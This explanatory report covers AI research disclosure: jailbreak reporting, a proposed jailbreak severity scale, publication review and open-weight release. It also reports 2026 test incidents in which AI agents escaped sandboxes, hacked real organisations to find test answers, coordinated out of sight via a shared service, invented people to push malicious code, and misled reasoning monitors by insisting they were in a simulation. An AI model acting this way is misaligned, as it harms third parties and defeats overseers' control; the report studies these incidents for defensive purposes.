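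The same jailbreak can work on models from several companies, so reporting it to only one developer may leave the others exposed. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues found no common standard for reporting red-teaming results, though Anthropic was trying out a process for passing sensitive findings to the people who needed them. Public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material, such as the model's written reasoning, that investigators often need to work out the cause.

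In June 2026 Anthropic committed to notifying US officials of significant jailbreaks, sharing its fixes for independent testing, and joining a government clearing house for software vulnerabilities. Officials would learn of problems sooner, but rival developers and academic researchers would still need someone to pass the information on to them.

### A scale for jailbreaks

A report is also hard to act on if people disagree about how serious the jailbreak is. On June 30, 2026, Anthropic proposed a severity scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme of trusted access for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic later published a fuller version, which scores a jailbreak on four questions.

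| Criterion | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How much does it add to an attacker's existing tools? | Other available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it help with? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
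| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain it? | It took months of specialist work, or the finder has kept it secret | It is already public |

The four scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level should be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores would have been. The company can raise the final level, for instance if no quick repair is possible, but cannot lower it.

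Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, even though the model would be doing the same thing, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

In *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the security newsletter Resilient Cyber compares the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the software industry has used for about two decades. A common score would help a company decide which reports to deal with first, and would give officials something more precise than the word "jailbreak" when deciding whether to intervene.

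The comparison also shows some difficulties with the new scale. Capability gain depends on what rival models can do that month, so a score can go out of date quickly. The developer has the best access for judging capability gain, but also the strongest interest in a low result. Publishing a jailbreak increases its discoverability, and therefore its severity score. That is reasonable as a measure of danger, but companies could use it to argue against public checks of their scores. The scale covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't help compare, for example, two jailbreaks that produce advice on biological weapons. In November 2026 Anthropic was still calling the scale an early draft and asking for comments.

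### Tests that reached real systems

Developers often measure hacking ability with an exercise called capture the flag. The testers hide a piece of information on a practice network and tell the model to break in and find it. They usually switch off the classifiers that would block the attempt and rely on the test environment to keep the model away from other people's computers. In 2026 several organisations found that models had reached computers outside the test environment.

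OpenAI disclosed the most extensive breach in July. Its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, exploited previously unknown flaws to get out of their sandboxes (isolated test computers). They broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to look for answers to the test. Agents that were supposed to be working separately had also used a shared software service as a message board to exchange discoveries and divide up the work.

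OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes much of this behavior to tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had already found the correct answer by cheating, but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly inferred that the grading would also check how they got it.

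In late May, staff had noticed agents using the message board and getting forbidden internet access, but the people who led the response to a related outage in July did not understand how important this was. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied them to these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

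OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models did not need to escape the test environment, because Irregular, which built the exercises, had left the internet connected after a misunderstanding with Anthropic. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

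Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic could easily have missed it too, because it had generally checked only a sample of test records after the fact. A random sample of 3,000 from those 141,006 runs would have had about an 88% chance of containing none of the six. Even the full search overlooked a set of records that contained another incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no further cases as severe.

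Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. By September it had decided that it should not have relied so much on what the models wrote. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, varying the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue, and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

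They then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These figures are uncertain because the models said they believed they were in a simulation, and this time they were right. But the simulation gives Anthropic a test it lacked before, a cybersecurity exercise that mixes signs of reality with signs of simulation and has no permitted solution.

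AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one challenge in July 2026, using seven models. AISI had connected the models to the internet to see what a capable attacker could do with them. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to argue for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

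Some of AISI's instructions had misled agents into thinking that the challenge had no legitimate solution. This can't fully explain the misbehavior, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. One run in twelve went wrong, compared with six in 141,006 at Anthropic. The tests were very different, and neither figure is an estimate of how often a model would misbehave for an ordinary customer.

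Meta and Google had similar incidents. Meta disclosed on August 5 that one of its models, Muse Spark 1.1, had hacked another company during a test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed the hack to a configuration error, and Fortune (2026) reported that Irregular had accidentally given the model internet access. US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive to question how the company contained the model and how it decided when to reduce safeguards for testing.

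Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, again in a test run by Irregular, and stopped once it identified the systems as real. Irregular said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July. Google confirmed the incidents only on September 18, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported them (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). A source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so their expectations differed. Because several competitors had hired Irregular, its mistake affected all of them. Irregular says it has since fixed the known problems. METR, which runs its own tests, found no sign of similar attacks in an initial search of its records.

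The incidents have changed how developers run these tests. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the practices it now asks of outside testers who use such models with reduced safeguards:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the testers check this before every evaluation.
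- The model first tries to break out under close human supervision, so that the testers can find and repair weaknesses.
- The testers confirm that each task has a solution.
- The instructions state which targets and actions are allowed. They tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is none.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if it goes out of bounds.

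OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. After a alert of the highest severity, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. AISI is building monitors that can block an action as it happens, and its testers must now justify any use of the open internet.

When Anthropic ran its new monitors on the records of the earlier incidents, the ones that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated misled the monitor too.

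Sealing off the network is more dependable, but it makes the test less realistic. A criminal using a stolen model would have the whole internet, including tools and information missing from a sealed test, so a model could look less dangerous in testing than it would be in use. AISI had accepted the risk of an open connection for this reason when models were weaker, and by its own account did not reconsider quickly enough as they improved. A sealed sandbox is now the better choice for most tests, since testers can copy many of the necessary tools into it beforehand. The few tests that need the internet should have someone ready to stop them.

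## What happens in a review before AI research is published?

A team that finds a way past a model's safeguards, or a better way to train a model, has to decide how much to disclose. A publication reviewer considers who could misuse the work and chooses the form of its release. Most AI research needs only a quick look. The Partnership on AI, a group of technology companies, academics and civil society organisations, thinks that publishing as openly as possible is probably the responsible choice in most cases.

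### The range of release options

| Choice | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | The paper, code, data and any trained model become public together | Nobody can take them back |
| Delay | The authors wait for a set date, or until a defence is ready | A rival may publish or launch first |
| Remove details | The paper appears without, for instance, its training data | Other researchers cannot fully check the results |
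| Share with selected readers | Experts who can check the work or prepare defences see it privately | Someone has to vet them, and those left out may complain of gatekeeping |
| Release in stages | A smaller or partial version comes out first, and the authors watch how people use it | Misuse of a weak version may reveal little about misuse of the full one |
| Give trusted access | Vetted users can run the model, but do not get its weights | Vetting takes work and favours established organisations |
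| Withhold | The work stays inside the organisation | Defenders lose it too |

Authors who delay a paper can announce its publication date in advance, which commits them to publishing but gives others time to prepare. They can wait for an event, such as news that another group is about to publish similar work. Or they can promise only to reconsider on a certain date, which leaves them free to keep postponing.

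Reviewers can combine these choices by treating each part of a research project differently. A company might publish a paper about a new method, give the code to a few academics and keep the trained model to itself. Such measures make misuse harder for a time, so fewer people can misuse the work and others have a chance to prepare. The Partnership on AI acknowledges that they often won't prevent misuse permanently.

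### One paper, step by step

Suppose researchers at an AI company have trained a model that studies a security update, works out which flaw it repairs, and writes a program to attack computers that have not yet installed the update. Their draft paper describes the method and reports results on 400 past updates. The researchers also want to release their code, the model's weights and the 12,000 worked examples they used for training.

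The reviewer starts by finding out what is new. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing a model with the tools people can already get, to find its "marginal risk". In this case, the reviewer runs a public model on the same 400 updates. The public model produces a working attack for 120 of them, usually after a day, while the new model succeeds on 260 and takes about an hour each time. When the new model's developers retrain it on a tenth of the examples, most of the improvement disappears. The danger therefore comes mainly from the training examples and the finished model, and the general idea of using AI to study updates adds little to it.

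Next, the reviewer considers who could use the work. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. In the example, a skilled developer could run the finished model on one rented server. A professional team would need several months to rebuild it from the paper, because they would have to write their own examples. An intelligence service may already have something similar. Criminals who could run such a tool but not build it would probably gain the most. The reviewer also has to consider that one capable team could rebuild the model and give it to everyone else.

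The model could also help defenders. A hospital could use it to decide which updates to install first, and software makers would learn how little time their customers have. But AI researchers cannot always warn someone who can fix the problem, as they could with an ordinary software flaw. The Partnership on AI gives the example of a paper on making realistic fake videos, where the weakness is in human eyesight and no company can repair it. Software makers could not fully solve the problem of customers who install updates slowly, but with some warning about the update-reading model, they could make more of their updates install automatically.

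The reviewer then looks for details to remove, most obviously the training examples and weights. To check that the rest isn't enough to rebuild the tool quickly, the reviewer asks an engineer who has not worked on the project to try rebuilding it from the edited draft. In one of the Partnership on AI's cautionary scenarios, an organisation misjudges which parts are safe to publish, and a student reconstructs the system from them. The cuts also prevent outsiders from confirming the success rate, so the company lets two university groups test the model on its servers.

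Someone then has to decide what to publish. The authors know the work best, but they need publications for their careers, and few researchers have training in risk assessment. Their managers may want to hide the method from competitors. The Partnership on AI has suggested a pool of outside experts, bound by strict non-disclosure agreements, who could advise on difficult cases. The company in the example uses a panel made up of one of these experts, a security engineer from another team, and a manager who has no product to sell. Most papers don't need a panel, and researchers would look for ways to avoid the review if every paper had to wait for one, so the company also uses a short checklist to approve low-risk work within days.

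Governments sometimes also want a say in what gets published, as they did with cryptography papers. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency disputed reports that it had asked AI companies to pause research on breaking encryption (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

The panel decides that the company should publish the edited paper after 90 days, without the training examples or weights. Large software makers get the full results immediately, and security firms can apply to use the model through the company's servers. The authors appeal because they have learned that another group will present similar work in six weeks. A senior scientist who was not on the panel shortens the delay to six weeks, since a longer delay would keep little from attackers. The scientist explains the decision in writing and sets a date to reconsider releasing the weights.

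Authors have good reason to appeal a delay, but the people a paper might harm usually don't know it exists. Nobody is likely to challenge a decision to publish too much unless the company assigns someone, such as its head of security, to do so.

### From GPT-2 to conference review

OpenAI made staged release famous in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that generates text. It published its paper with only a smaller version of the model, citing the risk of malicious use. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports that the full version followed eight months later and describes the controversy over publication norms at the time.

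In 2020 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS began requiring authors to submit a statement about the wider impact of their work. It also took advice from ethics reviewers and rejected four papers on ethical grounds. A rejection can hurt an author's career, but it does little to keep the information from spreading, because the author can still post the paper online. Conference review also happens after the researchers have finished the work, and they may have already shared it.

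The Partnership on AI followed in 2021 with six recommendations for individual researchers, leaders of research organisations, and conferences and journals. It addressed all three groups because one organisation's caution can easily fail or backfire if others follow different rules. For example, a company might delay a system while it works on safeguards, only for a competitor to launch a similar one without them. A team might keep dangerous training data private, and a conference that requires authors to publish their data might then reject its paper. A researcher might keep a discovery quiet and lose the credit for it.

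In September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the full GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers about such reviews. They emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Of these, 20% strongly agreed and 39% somewhat agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review. Zhang and colleagues defined this as a strong norm or policy of holding serious discussions about the ethics of publishing. A researcher could support such discussions but still object to letting a reviewer block a paper.

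In the same survey, 84% of respondents thought authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. Respondents were also less inclined to require the release of code and training data. This helps reviewers, because the parts that researchers are most willing to withhold are often the most useful to someone who wants to misuse the work.

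These results are a rough guide to opinion in the field. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, although academics and industry researchers gave similar answers about sharing. The survey is also seven years old, and when they answered, respondents had never seen a model that could break into real companies.

### Policies at AI organisations

Some organisations now begin the review long before anyone writes a paper. Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models for risks, describes its rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Staff weigh the likely benefits and harms of each experiment before running it. Every new project starts at the highest secrecy level, and anyone who wants to lower it has to justify the change. Apollo also shares sensitive information with as few people as is practical and redacts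 it from publications.

The starting level matters because reviewers are busy and many cases are uncertain. Under Apollo's rule, a project that nobody assesses stays secret, whereas at most universities it would be published. Apollo's default makes sense for a small organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, but a large university that adopted it would keep a lot of harmless research secret. Apollo's post describes only some of its norms, and does not specify who decides or whether a researcher can appeal.

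Anthropic uses trusted access for its Mythos models. Its November 2026 announcement of Mythos 5.2 invited applications from organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. Everyone else can use Fable 5.2, the version with stronger safeguards in those two fields. OpenAI also requires organisations to register before using its models that are best at exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

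Trusted access has an advantage over the other partial forms of release because the developer can revoke it. If a customer misuses Mythos, Anthropic can close the account, but it could not recall a paper or a set of downloaded weights. Trusted access also lets defenders use the full capability before most attackers have anything comparable. However, the developer has to keep checking its customers, since a criminal could steal a vetted company's login or an employee could misuse it.

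### When secrecy is also good for business

Google DeepMind's policy has more to do with competition, as its researchers describe it. Seven current and former research scientists told the *Financial Times* that the company had made it harder to publish. According to the newspaper's report, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers about generative AI have to wait six months, and authors often need to convince several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing. Three former researchers said that DeepMind was most reluctant to release innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made Google's Gemini model look worse than its rivals. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper today.

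Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind also reportedly held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A company could have a good reason to delay such a paper, to give the developer time to fix the flaw. It is harder to think of a safety reason for hiding a benchmark on which Gemini did badly.

*Shifting Tides*, a post on joshuaberkowitz.us, reports DeepMind's reply that the changes save researchers wasted effort by making clear early on what they can publish. The company also said that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year and follows a responsible disclosure policy. But the complaint was about the papers it holds back. Nothing in the scientists' account or this reply suggests that DeepMind presented the six-month wait as protection against misuse, and the wait looks more like ordinary trade secrecy.

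Brundage and colleagues worried in 2018 that companies would cite the risk of misuse to protect a commercial advantage. The Partnership on AI later gave a similar warning about policies that protect intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility". Outsiders can't easily tell whether a delay is meant for safety or commercial advantage, because holding back a new training method for six months keeps it from both criminals and competitors. A company could make its motives easier to judge by publishing its criteria, reporting how many papers it delayed for each reason, and letting an outside expert see the disputed cases. If it described most of its delays as safety measures but lifted them as soon as a rival published, readers could reasonably suspect a commercial motive.

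Commercial secrecy also hinders science. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, said in *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025) that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. Researchers around the world use AlphaFold to predict the structure of proteins. Her general point is reasonable, but the reported six-month wait applies to strategic papers on generative AI, so it would not necessarily have delayed AlphaFold. Her company builds AI tools for scientists, so it has an interest in other people's research staying public.

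Disputes over publication now also involve outside evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed a few days later. However, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026) cites two people familiar with the discussions who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to stop evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time.

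That restriction would protect secrets without changing the published findings. Editing the findings is more troublesome, because the details a company most wants to hide can be the ones readers need to judge a model's risk. In November, for example, Anthropic redacted evidence from a METR assessment, saying it could help other developers make faster progress. Non-disclosure agreements also restrict employees. That month The A.V. Club, in *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, reported on DeepMind researchers who wanted to be released from theirs.

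### Review before an open-weight release

Publishing a model's weights calls for a stricter review than publishing most papers, because the developer loses control of the whole model. Users can remove its safeguards through further training, called fine-tuning, and a small number of harmful examples can be enough. Tse and colleagues, who work for the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, therefore want reviewers to assess the most dangerous version that a well-resourced user could make. To allow this, the developer has to try to remove the safeguards itself and then measure what the model can do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that such tests can need a lot of computing power.

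The review places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights. A yellow-zone model needs a restricted or staged release, for instance to vetted researchers or through the developer's own servers. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes a tiered system, in which a model's openness depends on the evidence of safety and the circumstances of the release.

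Few developers test their open models this thoroughly. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a RAND study, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evaluations of 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. They had proposed evaluation practices for the particular risks of open weights. Only one family met the full standard, labelled PE1 to PE4, and most met none of it. The developers of the other 36 families published them without the tests that could have shown whether they were dangerous.

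Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in August 2026. The company had trained the model to be better at coding and at finding software flaws, and the model also became much better at exploiting them. It scored 54.4% on the ExploitBench test, up from 24.4% for its predecessor, though Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Z.ai offered the model through its own service but planned to hold back the weights for about two weeks while vetted security partners tested it, and published the weights after the tests.

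Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 to illustrate how a staged release can work, but three of the framework's contributors work for Z.ai, the model's developer. Two weeks is enough time to find some serious problems, but software makers worldwide would need much longer to fix the flaws such a model could find. The tests would be more convincing if Z.ai had announced beforehand what result would make it cancel the release.

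Moonshot, another Chinese developer, tried to reduce the danger by changing the model itself. While training Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company noticed that the model was getting better at hacking and traced this to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in a later stage of training. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to release and kept the general coding tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). This has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because users can't unlock a skill the model never learned.

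Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, in which models try to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

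The removals doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The released version still solved well over twice as many tasks as K3, so most of the new hacking ability remained. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing this comparison, since few developers have published one like it, but outsiders can't repeat it because the test is internal and the more dangerous version is not public.

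Results can also vary widely between tests. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, all of which required the model to run code of its choice on the target. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that K3 never managed this when US and British government testers tried it on 41 ExploitBench tasks in July. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks.

Moonshot does not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and it justified releasing K3.1 Pro by saying that the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Criminals could already download a DeepSeek model that scored slightly higher on the same test, which supports Moonshot's case.

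This rule would let a developer release almost anything once closed models were far enough ahead. AISI has estimated that open models are only four to seven months behind, and it warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Tse and colleagues caution that small increases in risk can add up over several releases, even if each release looks acceptable by itself. They want developers to periodically review whether the release threshold should move, and to consider how well society could withstand the harm at the time, which a comparison with closed models does not measure.

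## Does withholding AI research reduce misuse?

Withholding a paper reduces misuse only if attackers would not have got the same knowledge some other way. It can also increase misuse, because the people who would have built defences don't see the paper either. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to weigh these two effects. It followed the argument over GPT-2, in which both sides borrowed their reasoning from computer security. OpenAI described its staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the software industry's term for telling a program's maker about a flaw before making it public. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, drew on the same field to defend publishing his own team's language model immediately and in full, arguing that researchers need such tools to guard against their misuse.

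### What attackers and defenders gain from a paper

Publishing a result makes little difference to attackers who could discover it themselves or get it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common argument that researchers may as well publish because another group soon will. If every group relied on this argument, nobody would hold anything back. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make.

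Attackers also have to understand what they read and have the money and equipment to use it. The people who gain most from a publication are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Each part of a publication helps different people in that zone. The idea is most useful to a strong team that had come close to finding it. Code helps weaker teams, since a strong one could write its own from the paper, and model weights help anyone who cannot afford to train a model. AI coding agents have probably widened the zone since 2020, because someone who cannot turn a paper into a working program may now be able to get an AI model to do it.

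The same questions apply to defenders, but it also matters whether publication would lead more people to work on a fix, whether a good fix exists, and what it would cost to get everyone to adopt it. A warning is useful only if defenders learn something new from it, so it adds little when a technology has one obvious misuse. Some knowledge also helps one side much more than the other. For example, the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help someone build a bomb shelter.

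Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately consider only security. A paper could help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing for its contribution to medicine or the economy.

### Why software is a misleading guide

Disclosure works well for software because flaws are plentiful, attackers may well find a given flaw without help, and programmers can often repair it within weeks. The repair usually removes the problem completely, and millions of computers install it automatically. A researcher who warns the maker and waits for the repair before publishing therefore helps defenders much more than attackers.

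The custom already works less well for locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's locks, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

AI can create problems that are even harder to fix, because it can imitate people. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. The criminals exploited the habit of trusting a familiar voice, a useful habit that no company can fix with a software update. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but someone would have to run it on private calls and deal with the false alarms. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their forgeries. The University of Washington team that built Grover, a model that writes fake news for research,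 found that the articles its own detector missed were harder to catch afterwards, unless the team retrained the detector on many of them.

The table applies Shevlane and Dafoe's questions to three kinds of finding.

| Question | A software flaw | A way to make a virus spread more easily | A way to imitate voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often | Rarely, unless they have expert virologists | Some states would, but most criminals would not |
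| Who could use it once it is public? | Almost anyone, if the attack code is included | People with training and a laboratory | Almost anyone, if a working tool is included |
| Is there a fix? | Usually, within weeks | Perhaps a vaccine, after months or years | Only partial ones, such as calling back to check |
| How does the fix spread? | Automatic updates | Vaccination, person by person | Companies and families change their habits |

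A jailbreak can belong at either end of this range. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can train a new classifier and protect every customer at once, as Anthropic did for Fable 5. An open-weight model is more like the building with the master key, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. A researcher whose jailbreak works on both kinds of model can delay publication until the hosted models are protected, but waiting won't let developers fix the downloaded copies.

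Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They had no data on actual misuse, so their conclusion rests on an argument about how the two fields differ. They also advise judging a whole line of research instead of a single paper. Some critics of OpenAI's caution had said GPT-2's text was too hard to steer to be much use for propaganda, but researchers were already building models that were easier to steer.

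### Ten groups with the same result

One laboratory's decision to withhold a discovery may not matter if several others have made the same discovery. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that a group of well-meaning people will take a harmful step too often if any one of them can take it alone, because the person who acts will be whoever most overestimates the benefits.

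Suppose ten groups hold the same harmful result, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

With 20 groups it rises to 88%. None of these groups is reckless, since each is right nine times out of ten.

Shared review can greatly reduce the risk. If each group first had to convince an outside reviewer who makes the same mistake 10% of the time, its chance of publishing would fall to 1%, and the chance that any of the ten published would fall to just under 10%. A majority vote among the ten would be safer still, because six or more would have to be wrong together, which would happen about once in 7,000 cases.

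A veto for every group would create the opposite problem. If each of ten groups had a 10% chance of wrongly fearing a harmless result, at least one would block it 65% of the time. A majority vote guards against both mistakes, and Bostrom and colleagues suggest it as one plausible rule, without committing to it. If the groups can't consult one another, perhaps because describing the result would spread it, each could imagine how the vote would go. Or it could raise its own standard for publishing, since a group that is alone in wanting to publish is probably mistaken.

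These figures depend on the groups making independent mistakes. Researchers who have read the same papers and face the same competitors are likely to misjudge a risk in the same way. If their errors matched perfectly, adding a reviewer from the same circle would not help. One biosecurity specialist may improve an AI review panel more than several additional AI researchers would. The model also assumes that everyone acts for the common good, but an AI company may gain customers by releasing something. Anyone who has not agreed to respect the vote can also release the work despite it.

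Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not favour their principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret US history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong to do so. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, that more of it would slow progress almost everywhere, and that anyone who wants restraint should point to a specific harm. This is a good reason not to send every AI paper to a committee. It is less persuasive for the few papers that could do serious damage, because a group that wrongly withholds a paper can still publish it later, whereas publication can't be undone.

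### Two attempts to hold something back

GPT-2 is the best-known test in AI of how long a delay can last. In August 2019, about six months after OpenAI announced the model, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, and their colleagues released their own copy of the largest version, which OpenAI was still withholding. Gokaslan and Cohen, who described the work in *OpenGPT-2*, wanted to show that a malicious group could easily do the same. But *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, a first-hand account of another attempt that year, describes a long struggle with badly documented software.

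The students' success shows that OpenAI could not have kept such a model exclusive for long once it had published the method, but it doesn't show that the delay was useless. Two graduate students in machine learning at a leading university know far more than the typical spammer, who would have had to wait for someone else to do the work. The students ended that wait for everyone when they published their copy. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much misuse the delay prevented, and it may have prevented very little because GPT-2 was a weak model.

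In biology, the dispute over H5N1 bird flu tested whether authors could publish a paper but share its most dangerous details only with selected readers. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads among people. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed between people. The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and US officials sought advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity.

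The board had dealt with a similar question in 2005, when it quickly supported publishing work on the reconstructed 1918 flu virus (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014, *Restricted Science*). In December 2011, however, all 23 members recommended removing key details from both papers. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, they did so mainly because the likely benefits for vaccines and for monitoring birds did not justify the risk of misuse. The board could not compel anyone, but the journals and researchers agreed. *Science* did so on the condition that the government produce a written plan for giving the missing details to responsible scientists who needed them.

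No such plan emerged. In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization and called for full publication. In March the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and reversed its position, voting unanimously to support publishing one and 12 to 6 to support publishing the other (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The new drafts had persuaded most members that the viruses were less dangerous than they first seemed. But Ken Berns, a member of the board, gave a more practical reason, saying that there was no good international system for passing the details to the people who needed them and that no agency was willing to run one (Holtcamp, 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). *Nature* published its paper on May 2, 2012.

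Nobody put redaction into practice, so the episode provides no evidence on whether it would have reduced misuse. It does show that selective sharing needs an organisation to run it before the first difficult paper arrives. Selective sharing is easier when an AI company gives vetted users access to a model on the company's servers, but sharing a jailbreak or a training method selectively would need something like the system that the flu researchers lacked.

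The US government responded by moving the decision earlier. A policy issued that March required agencies to review proposals for certain experiments on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins before funding them. Early review avoids the problem of a finished manuscript already circulating among colleagues, and it may not take much work. Holtcamp cites a survey in which a first screening flagged only 2.9% of 3,444 progress reports from US-funded health research as having potential for misuse.

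A 2013 framework for H5N1 research also said that the government should not fund work on an enhanced virus unless the virus could arise naturally. Epstein considers this the framework's most important condition and criticises a 2024 policy for omitting it. If the virus might arise naturally, defenders have a reason to study it in advance, but otherwise the research creates the danger it is meant to prepare for. AI researchers who build a dangerous model to study it could similarly ask whether anyone else was likely to build one.

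### Withholding information from the model

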